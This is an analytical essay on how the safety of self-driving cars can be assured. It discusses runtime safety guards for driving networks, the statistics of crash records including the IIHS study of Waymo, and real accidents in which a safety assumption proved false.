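Guan and colleagues list runtime safety assurance among the open problems of end-to-end driving. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) adds five written rules to TFv6, a leading research network, without retraining it. The rules cover obstacles on the planned path, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and sharp steering at speed. Each rule limits the throttle, brake or steering, and the guard replaces any command outside the limits with the nearest permitted one.

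The guard was tested on Fail2Drive, which has 100 pairs of short simulated routes. Both routes in a pair contain the same hazard, but one uses familiar objects and layouts and the other uses unfamiliar ones.

| Share of routes | TFv6 alone | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Completed cleanly, familiar scenes | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Completed cleanly, unfamiliar scenes | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Collision with a pedestrian | 6.3% | 3.0% |
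| Collision with a fixed object | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Collision with a vehicle | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The completion rates for TFv6 without the guard come from the benchmark's public leaderboard, so differences between test set-ups may explain part of the change. On Bench2Drive, another benchmark with more familiar scenes, the guard lowered the success rate from 99.0% to 94.8%.

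The paper calls the guard's corrections "safe by construction", provided that perception reports the hazard correctly. But it doesn't prove that the rules keep the car safe, and its formulas alone don't guarantee it. For a red light at distance d, the guard computes √(2ad), the highest speed from which the car could stop in time with deceleration a. It then subtracts the current speed, divides by a fixed speed, and uses the result as an upper limit on the command, which ranges from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle).

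Suppose the stop line is 8 m away, the assumed braking is 4 m/s² and the fixed speed is 5 m/s. The highest safe speed is then 8 m/s. A car doing 8.5 m/s needs 9 m to stop at the assumed rate, but the rule requires only a tenth of full braking. The rule requires harder braking as the car gets closer, and safety margins or brakes stronger than assumed may still stop the car in time, but showing that they do would need a proof. The guard also weakens the limit when confidence that the light is red is lower.

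The guard gets most of its information from the network's outputs, so the objection about perception applies to it. Radar is a partial exception, since it can reveal a solid object that the network does not recognise. The test results are good evidence that simple rules prevent some crashes, but the guard, like the driver, has not been proved safe.

The guard can only restrict the network's output. When TFv6 planned a path into the oncoming lane, no permitted way forward remained, so the guard stopped the car. The benchmark recorded a timeout, but on a real road an oncoming vehicle might have hit the stopped car.

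### Where stopping is safe and where it is not

Suppose a self-driving car is doing 8 m/s on a residential street when its main computer fails. The fallback brakes at 4 m/s² and stops the car in 8 m. A driver 12 m behind at the same speed takes a second to react, brakes equally hard and needs 16 m. The 12 m gap plus the first car's 8 m stopping distance gives the driver 20 m, so the second car stops 4 m short of the first. Drivers who arrive later also need only 16 m to stop, and on most streets they can see a stationary car from further away than that, so stopping is a safe fallback here.

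Suppose the same failure happens at 30 m/s in the middle lane of a motorway. The car brakes at 6 m/s² and stops in 75 m. An attentive driver two seconds behind can stop too, with 30 m to spare. But a minute later, a lorry changes lanes at the last moment, and the driver behind it sees the stopped car only 60 m ahead. That driver travels 30 m before braking and hits the car at about 23 m/s (52 mph). A theorem that the car never hits anything ahead still holds. The weaker guarantee of Eberhart and colleagues explicitly assumes that nobody runs into the car from behind.

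The hard shoulder would be a better place to stop, but reaching it is a driving task. In the earlier example of the car two lanes from the shoulder, the two lane changes and the final braking take 13 s, during which the fallback has to perceive traffic in the neighbouring lanes. It cannot do this if it took over because the sensors failed. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) similarly argues that a vehicle that stops without analysing its surroundings is not minimising risk. Pulling over can also do harm, as when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023.

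Engineers call the state a car reaches after such a manoeuvre a minimal risk condition. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, stress that this is only the least risky state available at the time and may not be safe. They list nearly 30 reasons why a car might need to stop, including sudden ice and a lost radio connection, and note that there is little regulation on how to move it afterwards.

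Stopping as a fallback is safe only if everyone else can cope with a stationary car. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of cases where they could not. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in narrow streets in San Francisco and blocked traffic. In 2026, a robotaxi reportedly obstructed an ambulance crew on its way to a fatal shooting in Austin, Texas. The San Francisco case shows that a proof about one car can miss the effect of many cars stopping together. The reports cannot be used to estimate how often stopping causes trouble, because nobody counted the stops that went well.

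### False alarms and missed hazards

A guard cannot brake whenever it is uncertain, because stopping can be dangerous. Suppose it checks for obstacles ten times a second and falsely detects one in every million checks. It makes 36,000 checks an hour, so it would brake needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would have more than 1,000 false alarms a day.

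Requiring two detections in a row would remove most false alarms caused by random noise, but add another tenth of a second of delay, or 3 m of travel at 30 m/s. It would not help with a cloud of steam, which is still there at the next check. Ignoring small or faint obstacles would also reduce false alarms, but the guard would then miss some real ones.

*Synergistic Simplex* measures this drawback in a simple simulated case. A stationary obstacle sat in the next lane, where it posed no danger, and the main driver was made to miss it. The guard from *Perception Simplex*, which has no lane information, braked to a stop so often that the car finished only 1 of 10 runs. When the guard could use the main driver's lane estimates, it usually just released the throttle, and the car finished 7 of 10. Neither version hit anything. With the obstacle in the car's own lane, both guards stopped the car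 in time in every run, while the unguarded driver always crashed.

Another improvement is for the guard to send the planner the limit its command broke and let it try again, instead of braking at once. The new command must pass the same check, so the safety argument still holds. In a separate simulation with the obstacle in the car's lane, the planner found a safe way round in 29 of 39 runs.

Using the network's lane estimates in the guard is riskier, because safety standards normally keep unverified outputs out of it. Bansal and colleagues prove that the new guard preserves the original guarantee if lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other. The guarantee covers only cases where obstacle detection fails and lane detection works. They argue that a car with faulty lane detection was already unsafe, since it might drift into oncoming traffic. But in their experiment,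 a single network produces both outputs from the same sensors. If low sun made the network miss a stopped car and misplace the lane boundary, the new guard might only release the throttle where the old one would have braked.

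## What crash records can and cannot show

A company that cannot prove its cars are safe can drive them on real roads, count the crashes and compare the rate with that of human drivers. This does not require a mathematical description of pedestrians or fog, because the cars encounter both on the road. But the worst crashes are rare, so the cars have to drive a great many miles before the count is reliable.

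### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a fleet has fatal crashes at random, at an average rate of L per mile. In n miles the expected number is Ln, and the chance of having none is e^(−Ln). If that chance is small, a clean record is good evidence that the true rate is below L. To claim this with confidence C, the fleet needs

e^(−Ln) ≤ 1 − C, which gives n ≥ −ln(1 − C)/L.

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the fleet must drive without a failure for about three times the average distance between failures at rate L.

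Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation published the best-known version of this calculation in 2016. They calculated that, against a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, driverless cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that they had a lower death rate. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

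The required mileage has hardly changed since. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) gives a rate of 1.10 for 2025, which puts it at 272 million miles. But the fleets have grown, and by the end of June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car.

The rule describes the best case, in which the fleet has no fatal crashes. After one fatal crash, the fleet must drive 4.7 times the average distance instead of 3, and after two, 6.3 times. A fleet that is only slightly safer than human drivers must drive much farther to show it. If its true death rate is 20% below the national rate, it would have about 88 deaths in 10 billion miles, compared with 110 for human drivers. A count of that size typically varies by about 9 in either direction by chance, so even over that distance, the difference of 22 is only moderately convincing.

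### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation uses a much stricter target, less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that nobody can show through testing that software meets this target. A billion hours is 114,000 years, and the zero-failure rule requires three times that. Roohi and colleagues repeat the original RSS paper's calculation for cars, in which 1,000 people would have to drive around the clock for 114 years.

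Human drivers fall far short of this standard. At the US average speed of about 31 mph, 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles is one death in about 3 million hours of driving. Counting crashes can therefore show that a car is safer than a human driver, but not that it is as reliable as an airliner's controls.

Butler and Finelli also considered the shortcut of building two systems and multiplying their failure rates. Suppose a camera system fails to see an obstacle once in 10,000 hours and a lidar system once in 100,000. Engineers can measure both rates. If the failures are independent, both systems fail together once in a billion hours. But if thick fog blinds both in one hour out of every million, they fail together at least a thousand times as often. Showing that such shared causes are rare enough takes as much testing as proving the original claim.

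Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London reached a similar conclusion in the same year with a different argument. Suppose engineers start with no knowledge of a system's failure rate and consider every value equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the chance that the system will run another s hours without one is t/(t + s). A system that has run for a year without failing therefore has only an even chance of doing so for another year. Anyone much more confident than that needs other evidence, such as knowledge of how the system was built.

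A simulator can easily supply billions of hours of driving, but the result then depends on the simulator's model of traffic, a weakness it shares with a proof.

### Every update starts a new count

The rule assumes that the rate stays the same, but companies often change their software. Roohi and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, even a small update requires collecting all the data again.

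Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and gets new software every six weeks, so each version drives 24 million miles. If a version has no deaths in those miles, the record shows only that its death rate is below 12.5 per 100 million miles, which is 11 times the national figure.

Waymo pools the miles from all its versions, and argues that researchers have long done the same when studying automatic braking from several manufacturers. Pooling is a fair way to measure the fleet's record so far, but a less reliable guide to the version now on the road. If a fleet drives 250 million miles at 0.5 deaths per 100 million, and then a bad update raises the rate to 5 for the next 20 million, the expected total is 2.25 deaths in 270 million miles, or 0.83 per 100 million. The pooled rate is still below the national rate, although the current cars are more than four times as deadly as the average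 human driver.

An update usually leaves most of the software unchanged, so crash records from earlier versions still provide some evidence about the new one. No formula determines how much, so people have to use their judgement. A proof also covers only one version, but a computer can check a new proof far faster than a fleet can drive another 272 million miles.

### The IIHS study

Less serious crashes are common enough to count much sooner. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, published *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four cities from 2021 to 2024.

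Companies and human drivers report different things. NHTSA required companies to report any physical contact, including a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. Human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Comparing the two sets of reports directly would make almost any automated car look dangerous.

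Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 reports from all companies. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They excluded those that happened off public roads, were not crashes, or occurred while a person was driving, and two that lacked a usable description. For each of the remaining 736, they read the description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors and the vehicle's company branding. An airbag deployment was always enough for a crash to count, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene usually was not. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the rest.

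They judged 80 of the crashes reportable and another 79 possibly reportable, and counted both groups. In 64 of these crashes, Waymo's cars were driving with nobody at the wheel. The cars drove almost exactly 50 million miles that way, so they had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75% fewer).

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
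|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |

Austin was the only city where Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers, by 3 or 4% depending on the rounding. Waymo had 2 crashes there, and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate. The data fit any true Waymo rate from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. Teoh told ABC7 San Francisco in *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) that Austin had too little data for an accurate comparison.

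Waymo's driverless cars have a lower crash rate than humans only after the researchers remove the crashes they judged too minor to count. Before that, Waymo had 372 crashes, or 7.4 per million miles, which is well above the human rate. The researchers removed 308 of them. To match the human rate, Waymo would have needed 203 reportable crashes, so the researchers would have to have wrongly removed 139 of the 308. A check against police involvement suggests that they did not. Across all companies, the reports mentioned the police in 16% of the crashes judged too minor to count. Adding back 16% of Waymo's 308 would raise its rate to about 2.3 per million miles, still 44% below the human rate.

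Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often, though the confidence interval just includes no difference. A car that often braked because of false alarms, the problem with safety guards, would probably be hit from behind more than other cars, so there is no sign in these data that false alarms were causing many crashes.

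### What the comparison leaves out

The study excluded motorways because Waymo did not yet use them without a driver. Almost half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Nobody has mileage figures by speed limit, so the researchers could not correct for this difference.

Missing mileage figures can also make robotaxis look worse than they are. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) calls it unexpected that a larger share of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark (41% against 27%). But if robotaxis do more of their driving at night, a larger share would be expected even if darkness gave them no trouble.

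Empty cars also complicate the injury figures. Teoh and colleagues found 81% fewer injury crashes, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside to be hurt. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's cars still drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. Waymo responds that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and its airbag crashes are down by about as much as its injury crashes. This suggests that empty seats explain only a small part of the difference.

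The average human crash rate includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. A system that crashes less often than this average benefits the public, but Teoh and colleagues say that a lower crash rate than humans have does not make a system "safe". Their result applies only to Waymo, because other companies do not publish enough mileage data to calculate a rate.

### Waymo's own figures and the question of deaths

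Waymo publishes a larger comparison, which runs to June 2026 and adds Atlanta. It shows 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the same city streets, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death (3, where human drivers would have had about 58). If the estimate of 58 is right, the reduction in these serious crashes is at least 85%, even allowing for chance. Austin no longer looks like an exception. Waymo had driven 21 million miles there by June 2026, with 84% fewer injury crashes.

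Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but it publishes the underlying data, and the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues also finds in its favor. The human crash rates used for comparison are less reliable. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study uses about 1.3. Waymo adds an allowance for unreported crashes, which raises its figure by roughly half. Most of the remaining gap presumably arises because Waymo weights its figure towards the crowded central streets where its cars drive, while the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's crash rate is well below either human rate, but the size of the difference is less certain than a figure such as 90% suggests.

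Neither comparison settles whether the cars cause fewer deaths. The IIHS study found no fatal Waymo crashes in 50 million miles. At the human rate in its data, the expected number is 1.1, so cars with that same rate would still have a 33% chance of having none.

观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes the chief executive of Waymo's parent company as saying in October that Waymo had passed 300 million autonomous miles. This is more than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but it does not show that Waymo has met their test, which requires a record with no deaths. Waymo's summary groups fatal crashes with serious-injury crashes, so up to 3 of its crashes to June could have been fatal.

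The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 2.2 times per 100 million miles. This is twice the national figure, partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts once for each driver. The distance needed at 95% confidence depends on both the benchmark and the number of fatal crashes:

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed, benchmark of 1.10 | Miles needed, benchmark of 2.2 |
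|---|---|---|
| 0 | 272 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 431 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 572 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 705 million | 352 million |

With the more suitable benchmark, 271 million miles would support a claim about deaths if there had been at most one fatal crash, but not if there had been two. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

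Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with the company's software in place of each driver. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Together with the large fall in serious injuries, this indirect evidence makes it likely that the cars also cause fewer deaths, but it falls short of showing that they do.

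### Failures that an average hides

A crash record gives an average rate for one fleet in the conditions it has already driven in. Waymo notes that its cities get no appreciable snow, so the record contains almost no evidence about driving in snow. The company expects similar results as it moves into new areas because it assesses each new version before release. That may be right, but the company's confidence is based on those assessments rather than on the crash record.

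Failures that many cars share are a more serious problem, because the zero-failure rule assumes that crashes are independent. This is roughly true of human drivers, since one person falling asleep at the wheel doesn't make others fall asleep. But every car in a robotaxi fleet may run the same software and so share the same faults. TechSpot reports that Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into construction zones on freeways.

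Suppose a fleet drives 300 million miles a year, in which human drivers would kill about 3 people. Its software has a hidden fault with a one in ten chance each year of killing 100 people in a single day. On average the fleet kills 10 people a year, about three times as many as human drivers would. But it has a 73% chance of going three years, or 900 million miles, without a death, and its record would then look much safer than that of human drivers.

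For a fault like this, the number of years observed matters and the number of miles hardly does, because either all the cars encounter the trigger or none do. By the zero-failure rule, it would take nearly 30 years without a failure to show that the annual chance of one is below one in ten.

Deliberate attacks are even harder to assess from past data. An attacker who finds a way into the cars can choose when to use it, and may wait until the fleet is large. Years without an attack may only mean that nobody has found a way in yet.

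Crash records leave out failures that don't cause a crash. On July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymo cars blocked streets in San Francisco. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San Jose State University, told ABC7 San Francisco that the IIHS study was too narrow because it left out such incidents. His criticism is fair when people treat a crash rate as a full account of safety, but it gives no reason to doubt the crash rate itself.

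### Joining counts to proofs

A proof can cover situations that come up once in a billion drives, and it holds for every car that runs the same controller, but it depends on its model being accurate. A crash record does not rely on a model, but it includes each danger only as often as the cars have encountered it.

He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, propose to combine the two. Let x be a scenario, meaning a whole sequence of events on the road, and let f(x) be 1 if the car fails in it and 0 if it does not. An ordinary safety proof has to show that f(x) = 0 for every x. He and colleagues think this is out of reach for cars in varied traffic, and would instead prove that

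E[f(x)] < θ.

The left side is the car's failure rate, calculated as the average of f over scenarios, weighted by how often each one occurs. The threshold θ is the risk society will accept. Engineers would start with a value of θ they can prove the car meets, then improve the car and lower θ step by step. Because some failures are allowed, much of the proof can use statistical methods. For things that react to the car, such as people who try to defeat its safety measures, the proposal assumes the worst reasonable behaviour instead of an average.

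He and colleagues say this is as reliable as an ordinary proof and almost as feasible as testing in simulation. The claim about reliability is too generous, because the result depends on knowing how often each scenario occurs. Suppose engineers prove a failure rate of one in 10 million drives, and half of the failures involve a child who steps out too close for the car to stop. If children do this ten times as often as the engineers assumed, the true rate is about one in 1.8 million, or 5.5 times the proven rate, even though the proof contains no error. Rare scenarios contribute most of the risk, and their frequencies are the hardest to measure.

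A simpler way to combine counts with proofs, close to Manheim's plan for RSS, is to measure how often each of the proof's assumptions fails. If a car is proved safe whenever those assumptions hold, it can fail only when at least one of them is false. Its failure rate is therefore no higher than the sum of the rates at which the assumptions fail. Engineers can measure some of these rates much faster than by driving a fleet, for instance by wearing out brakes on a test rig or running new perception software on old recordings.

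This limit can be far too pessimistic. The simulated aircraft in the study by Li and colleagues, for example, stayed within bounds on every test landing despite frequent breaches of its perception contract. Proving a death rate below the national one this way would require all the assumptions together to fail less than once in about 90 million miles. Brakes may be that reliable, but on an ordinary street at ordinary speeds, people plainly step out within a car's stopping distance more often than that.

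## Accidents in which an assumption was false

Accident investigators often reconstruct events second by second, so their reports show exactly how an assumption failed. None of the vehicles below had a formal safety proof. If one had, its accident would have meant that the model, the specification, an assumption or the code was wrong.

### Two aircraft that behaved as designed

On September 14, 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain as a storm front crossed the airport. An A320 slows down with wheel brakes, spoilers (panels that rise from the wings and reduce lift) and thrust reversers. Spoilers and reversers are dangerous in flight, so the computers kept them locked until sensors indicated that the aircraft was on the ground. According to the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994),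 the reversers needed a load of at least 6,300 kg on each main landing-gear leg. The spoilers needed either that load or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both legs.

The crew had heard warnings of sudden wind changes, so they flew about 20 knots faster than normal and banked to the right against a crosswind. The right wheels touched down 770 m along the 2,800 m runway. The left landing gear registered contact nine seconds later, at 1,525 m, and the spoilers and reversers began to work only then. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment. A pilot and a passenger died.

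By a rough calculation, immediate braking might have stopped the aircraft on the runway, without the nine-second delay. The aircraft touched down at 170 knots (87.5 m/s) with 2,030 m of runway ahead, and later slowed at an average of 2.1 m/s². At that rate it needed 87.5²/(2 × 2.1), or about 1,820 m, to stop. The spoilers take two seconds to rise, however, which would have used up most of the 210 m margin.

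The commission put the crew's decisions first among the causes. The crew landed with an 18-knot tailwind, above the 10-knot limit, although a cockpit display showed the wind. But the commission also named the braking logic as a factor and asked Airbus to consider an emergency override.

A proof that the spoilers never rise in flight would have been correct, because it needs to assume only that if both landing gear legs carry 6,300 kg, the aircraft is on the ground. A proof of prompt braking needs the converse, that if the aircraft is on the ground, both legs soon carry 6,300 kg. This was false at Warsaw because the wings were still supporting much of the weight. If the specification covered only unwanted deployment, it was incomplete, and if it also required prompt braking, a proof that the system met it would have rested on a false assumption.

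Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. A software function called MCAS was designed to push the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. Each aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On the Indonesian flight, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. On the Ethiopian flight, it read about 75 degrees while the other read about 15. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots corrected, and MCAS pushed it down again.

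The software worked as designed. Indonesia's accident investigators found that Boeing had considered one sensor acceptable because it expected pilots to recognise a fault and respond correctly. A safety proof would have relied on two false assumptions, one about the sensor and one about the pilots.

### Leveson's argument

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who has worked on software safety since about 1980, argues that software can meet all its requirements and still contribute to an accident. Software can hurt people only through the machine it controls, and the same signal to that machine may be harmless in one setting and deadly in another. Safety is therefore a property of the whole system, including its operators and surroundings, and examining the software alone cannot establish it.

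One of Leveson's examples is navigation software that worked safely in the Ariane 4 rocket. The software depended on an assumption about that rocket's flight path, but engineers reused it in Ariane 5, which gained horizontal speed faster. On Ariane 5's first flight, in 1996, a value related to that speed did not fit into 16 bits, so the navigation system shut down and the rocket was lost.

Leveson reports that among hundreds of software-related accidents, she has never found one in which the requirements were correct, complete and safe but programmers implemented them wrongly. She concludes that formal verification would not have prevented these accidents, because it can only compare one formal description with another.

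Leveson's experience is strong evidence that requirements deserve more attention than code. But few real systems have complete requirements, so her statement can be true even when a programmer makes a mistake. In the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose accidents she investigated, an 8-bit counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the program then skipped a safety check. One patient received a fatal overdose. An attempt to prove that the check always ran would have failed and exposed the error.

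A formal description can also include the physical system. When Platzer and Quesel tried to prove their first train model safe, they found missing requirements, the kind of error Leveson worries about. Her argument is therefore strongest against proofs that cover only code.

In 2012, the German computer scientist Theodor Tempelmeier made a related argument, giving three examples in which safety could still fail despite a perfect formal proof. The cause is the environment in the first, knowledge about the world that the proof leaves out in the second, and a neighbouring system that misbehaves in the third. He wanted users of formal methods to know these limits, but did not advise against using the methods.

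The environment made an assumption false at Warsaw, but a neighbouring system can do so too, as in the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany. The collision-avoidance systems on the two aircraft gave compatible advice, telling one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller, unaware of this, told the first crew to descend. They obeyed the controller, and 71 people died. The ACAS X proof would not have covered this case either, because it assumes that pilots follow the system's advice.

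### A pedestrian outside a crosswalk

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was travelling at 45 mph and detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Smart Cities Dive reports that the car's programming did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

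The car was then about 110 m away. With the half-second reaction and 8 m/s² braking of the earlier examples, it could have stopped in about 35 m. But the software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 24 m away. The software was designed not to use emergency braking just to soften a crash. It left that braking to the operator, who was looking at her phone. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

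The assumptions that pedestrians cross only at crosswalks and that the operator watches the road were both false. The specification was arguably wrong too. By the same arithmetic, hard braking in the last 1.2 seconds would have cut the impact speed from 39 to about 30 mph. A specification that only forbids collisions treats both impacts as equally bad, so it does not require braking once a collision is certain.

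### A person under the car

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned. The robotaxi had been tracking both the woman and the Nissan. Almost two seconds before they collided, it predicted that their paths might cross, but its software did not account for collisions between other road users.

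The woman entered the robotaxi's lane 21.5 feet (6.6 m) ahead of it, when it was travelling at 18.4 mph (8.2 m/s). Braking at 8 m/s², it needed 4.2 m to stop, which left 2.4 m, or about 0.3 s, for the brakes to respond. The technical report also found that immediate braking would have avoided contact. The robotaxi sent its braking command about half a second after she entered the lane, and it ran her over.

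The robotaxi stopped, but moved off again after a twentieth of a second. Its software had misclassified the event as a side impact and began to pull over, a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk. The robotaxi dragged the woman about 20 feet and stopped only because a wheel was slipping. The technical report identified no hardware or software failure.

The first impact showed that the model left out the danger that one road user poses to another. The dragging came from a false assumption that the car was free to move. A proof that the pull-over manoeuvre avoids every detected obstacle could have been correct without preventing the dragging, because the car did not detect the woman underneath it.

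### Waymo and school buses

US drivers must normally stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus with flashing red lights. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed and then drove past. According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software also had a rule against getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. After an update changed how the software predicted other vehicles' behaviour, it sometimes classified the waiting car as an obstruction to the bus, and this rule overrode the duty to wait. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. It recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles and had installed a fix on all of them by November 17.

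The error was in the specification, which did not rank two reasonable rules correctly. The rule about priority vehicles existed before the update but had not caused this behaviour. Waymo's recall over freeway construction zones had a partly similar cause. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes some of those cases to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

The fix did not end the school bus incidents. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). This time a proof would have failed because it assumed the remote worker would answer correctly.

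NHTSA began to investigate the fix in November 2026. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused them, and several different faults may be involved. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, reports Waymo's reply that it has received no school bus citation since March.

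### A flooded road in 2026

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* places the incident in San Antonio, Texas. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down but drove on. Waymo recalled the software on 3,791 vehicles. It also temporarily narrowed the cars' operational design domain by stopping them from driving at times and places with a high risk of such flooding.

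Perception worked in this case, but the specified response was wrong. Slowing down helps with most hazards, but not with deep water. A watertight 2.2-tonne car measuring 4.7 by 1.9 m would float once the water rose about 25 cm above its floor. As the water lifts the car, its tyres lose grip, and the braking strength b in the usual proofs falls towards zero. A proof that the car can always stop would no longer apply, however slowly the car entered the water.

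### Would a written assumption have helped?

Supporters of formal methods reply to Leveson that proofs make such assumptions explicit. Luckcuck (2020), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, emphasises that these methods can describe a system's behaviour unambiguously. A theorem prover rejects a proof that uses an unstated condition, so its users have to list their assumptions, which other people can then challenge. Engineers can then build monitors, like those of ModelPlex, for the conditions that sensors can check.

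The table applies this reply to each case. Its last column is a judgement made with hindsight.

| Case | Condition a proof would have needed | Warning available beforehand | Would writing it down have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | Both legs soon carry 6,300 kg; tailwind at most 10 knots | Cockpit wind display | Probably |
| 737 MAX | The angle reading is nearly correct | Second sensor disagreed | Very likely |
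| Tempe | People cross only at crosswalks; the operator is watching | Car tracked her for 5.6 s; camera faced the operator | Very likely |
| San Francisco, first impact | No other vehicle knocks a person into the lane | Predicted paths crossed | Possibly |
| San Francisco, dragging | Nobody is under the car | Side camera showed her legs | Probably |
| School buses, 2025 | No other rule overrides the duty to wait | A failed proof attempt | Very likely |
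| School bus, January 2026 | The remote worker answers correctly | Stop arms still extended | Doubtful |
| Flooded road | The tyres keep their grip | Car detected the water | Only with a better response |

The 737 MAX is the clearest case for a monitor. Boeing's revised software compares the readings from the two angle-of-attack sensors and disables MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. On the Ethiopian flight, they differed by about 60 degrees.

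In the Tempe case, a reviewer would very likely have rejected a written assumption that nobody crosses a city street outside a crosswalk. Even if the reviewer had accepted it, a monitor could have slowed the car when an object moved across the road outside a crosswalk. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber later told the NTSB its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

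For the school buses, trying to write a proof would probably have been enough to expose the flaw. Suppose the specification is that a car waiting for a bus stays still until the red lights stop flashing. The proof would have to cover every possible output of the prediction software, including "this car is blocking the bus", and the attempt would show that the car could then move. It could have shown this before the update made the problem visible on the road. The proof would still have to assume that the car recognises the lights, so it would not have settled the January incident.

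The San Francisco dragging is a harder case, because a designer who never imagined a person under the car would not have listed the assumption that nobody was there. A more general condition, that all the space the car is about to move through is empty, would have covered it. Designers would then have had to ask how the car could check this, since its lidar could not detect anything directly underneath it. A sensible answer is to keep the car still until somebody has checked. Remote staff connected to the car's video within five seconds of the impact. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman's second paper on the crash, concludes that waiting for their confirmation could have prevented the dragging. Waiting is not always safe either, which makes it hard to find a safe fallback.

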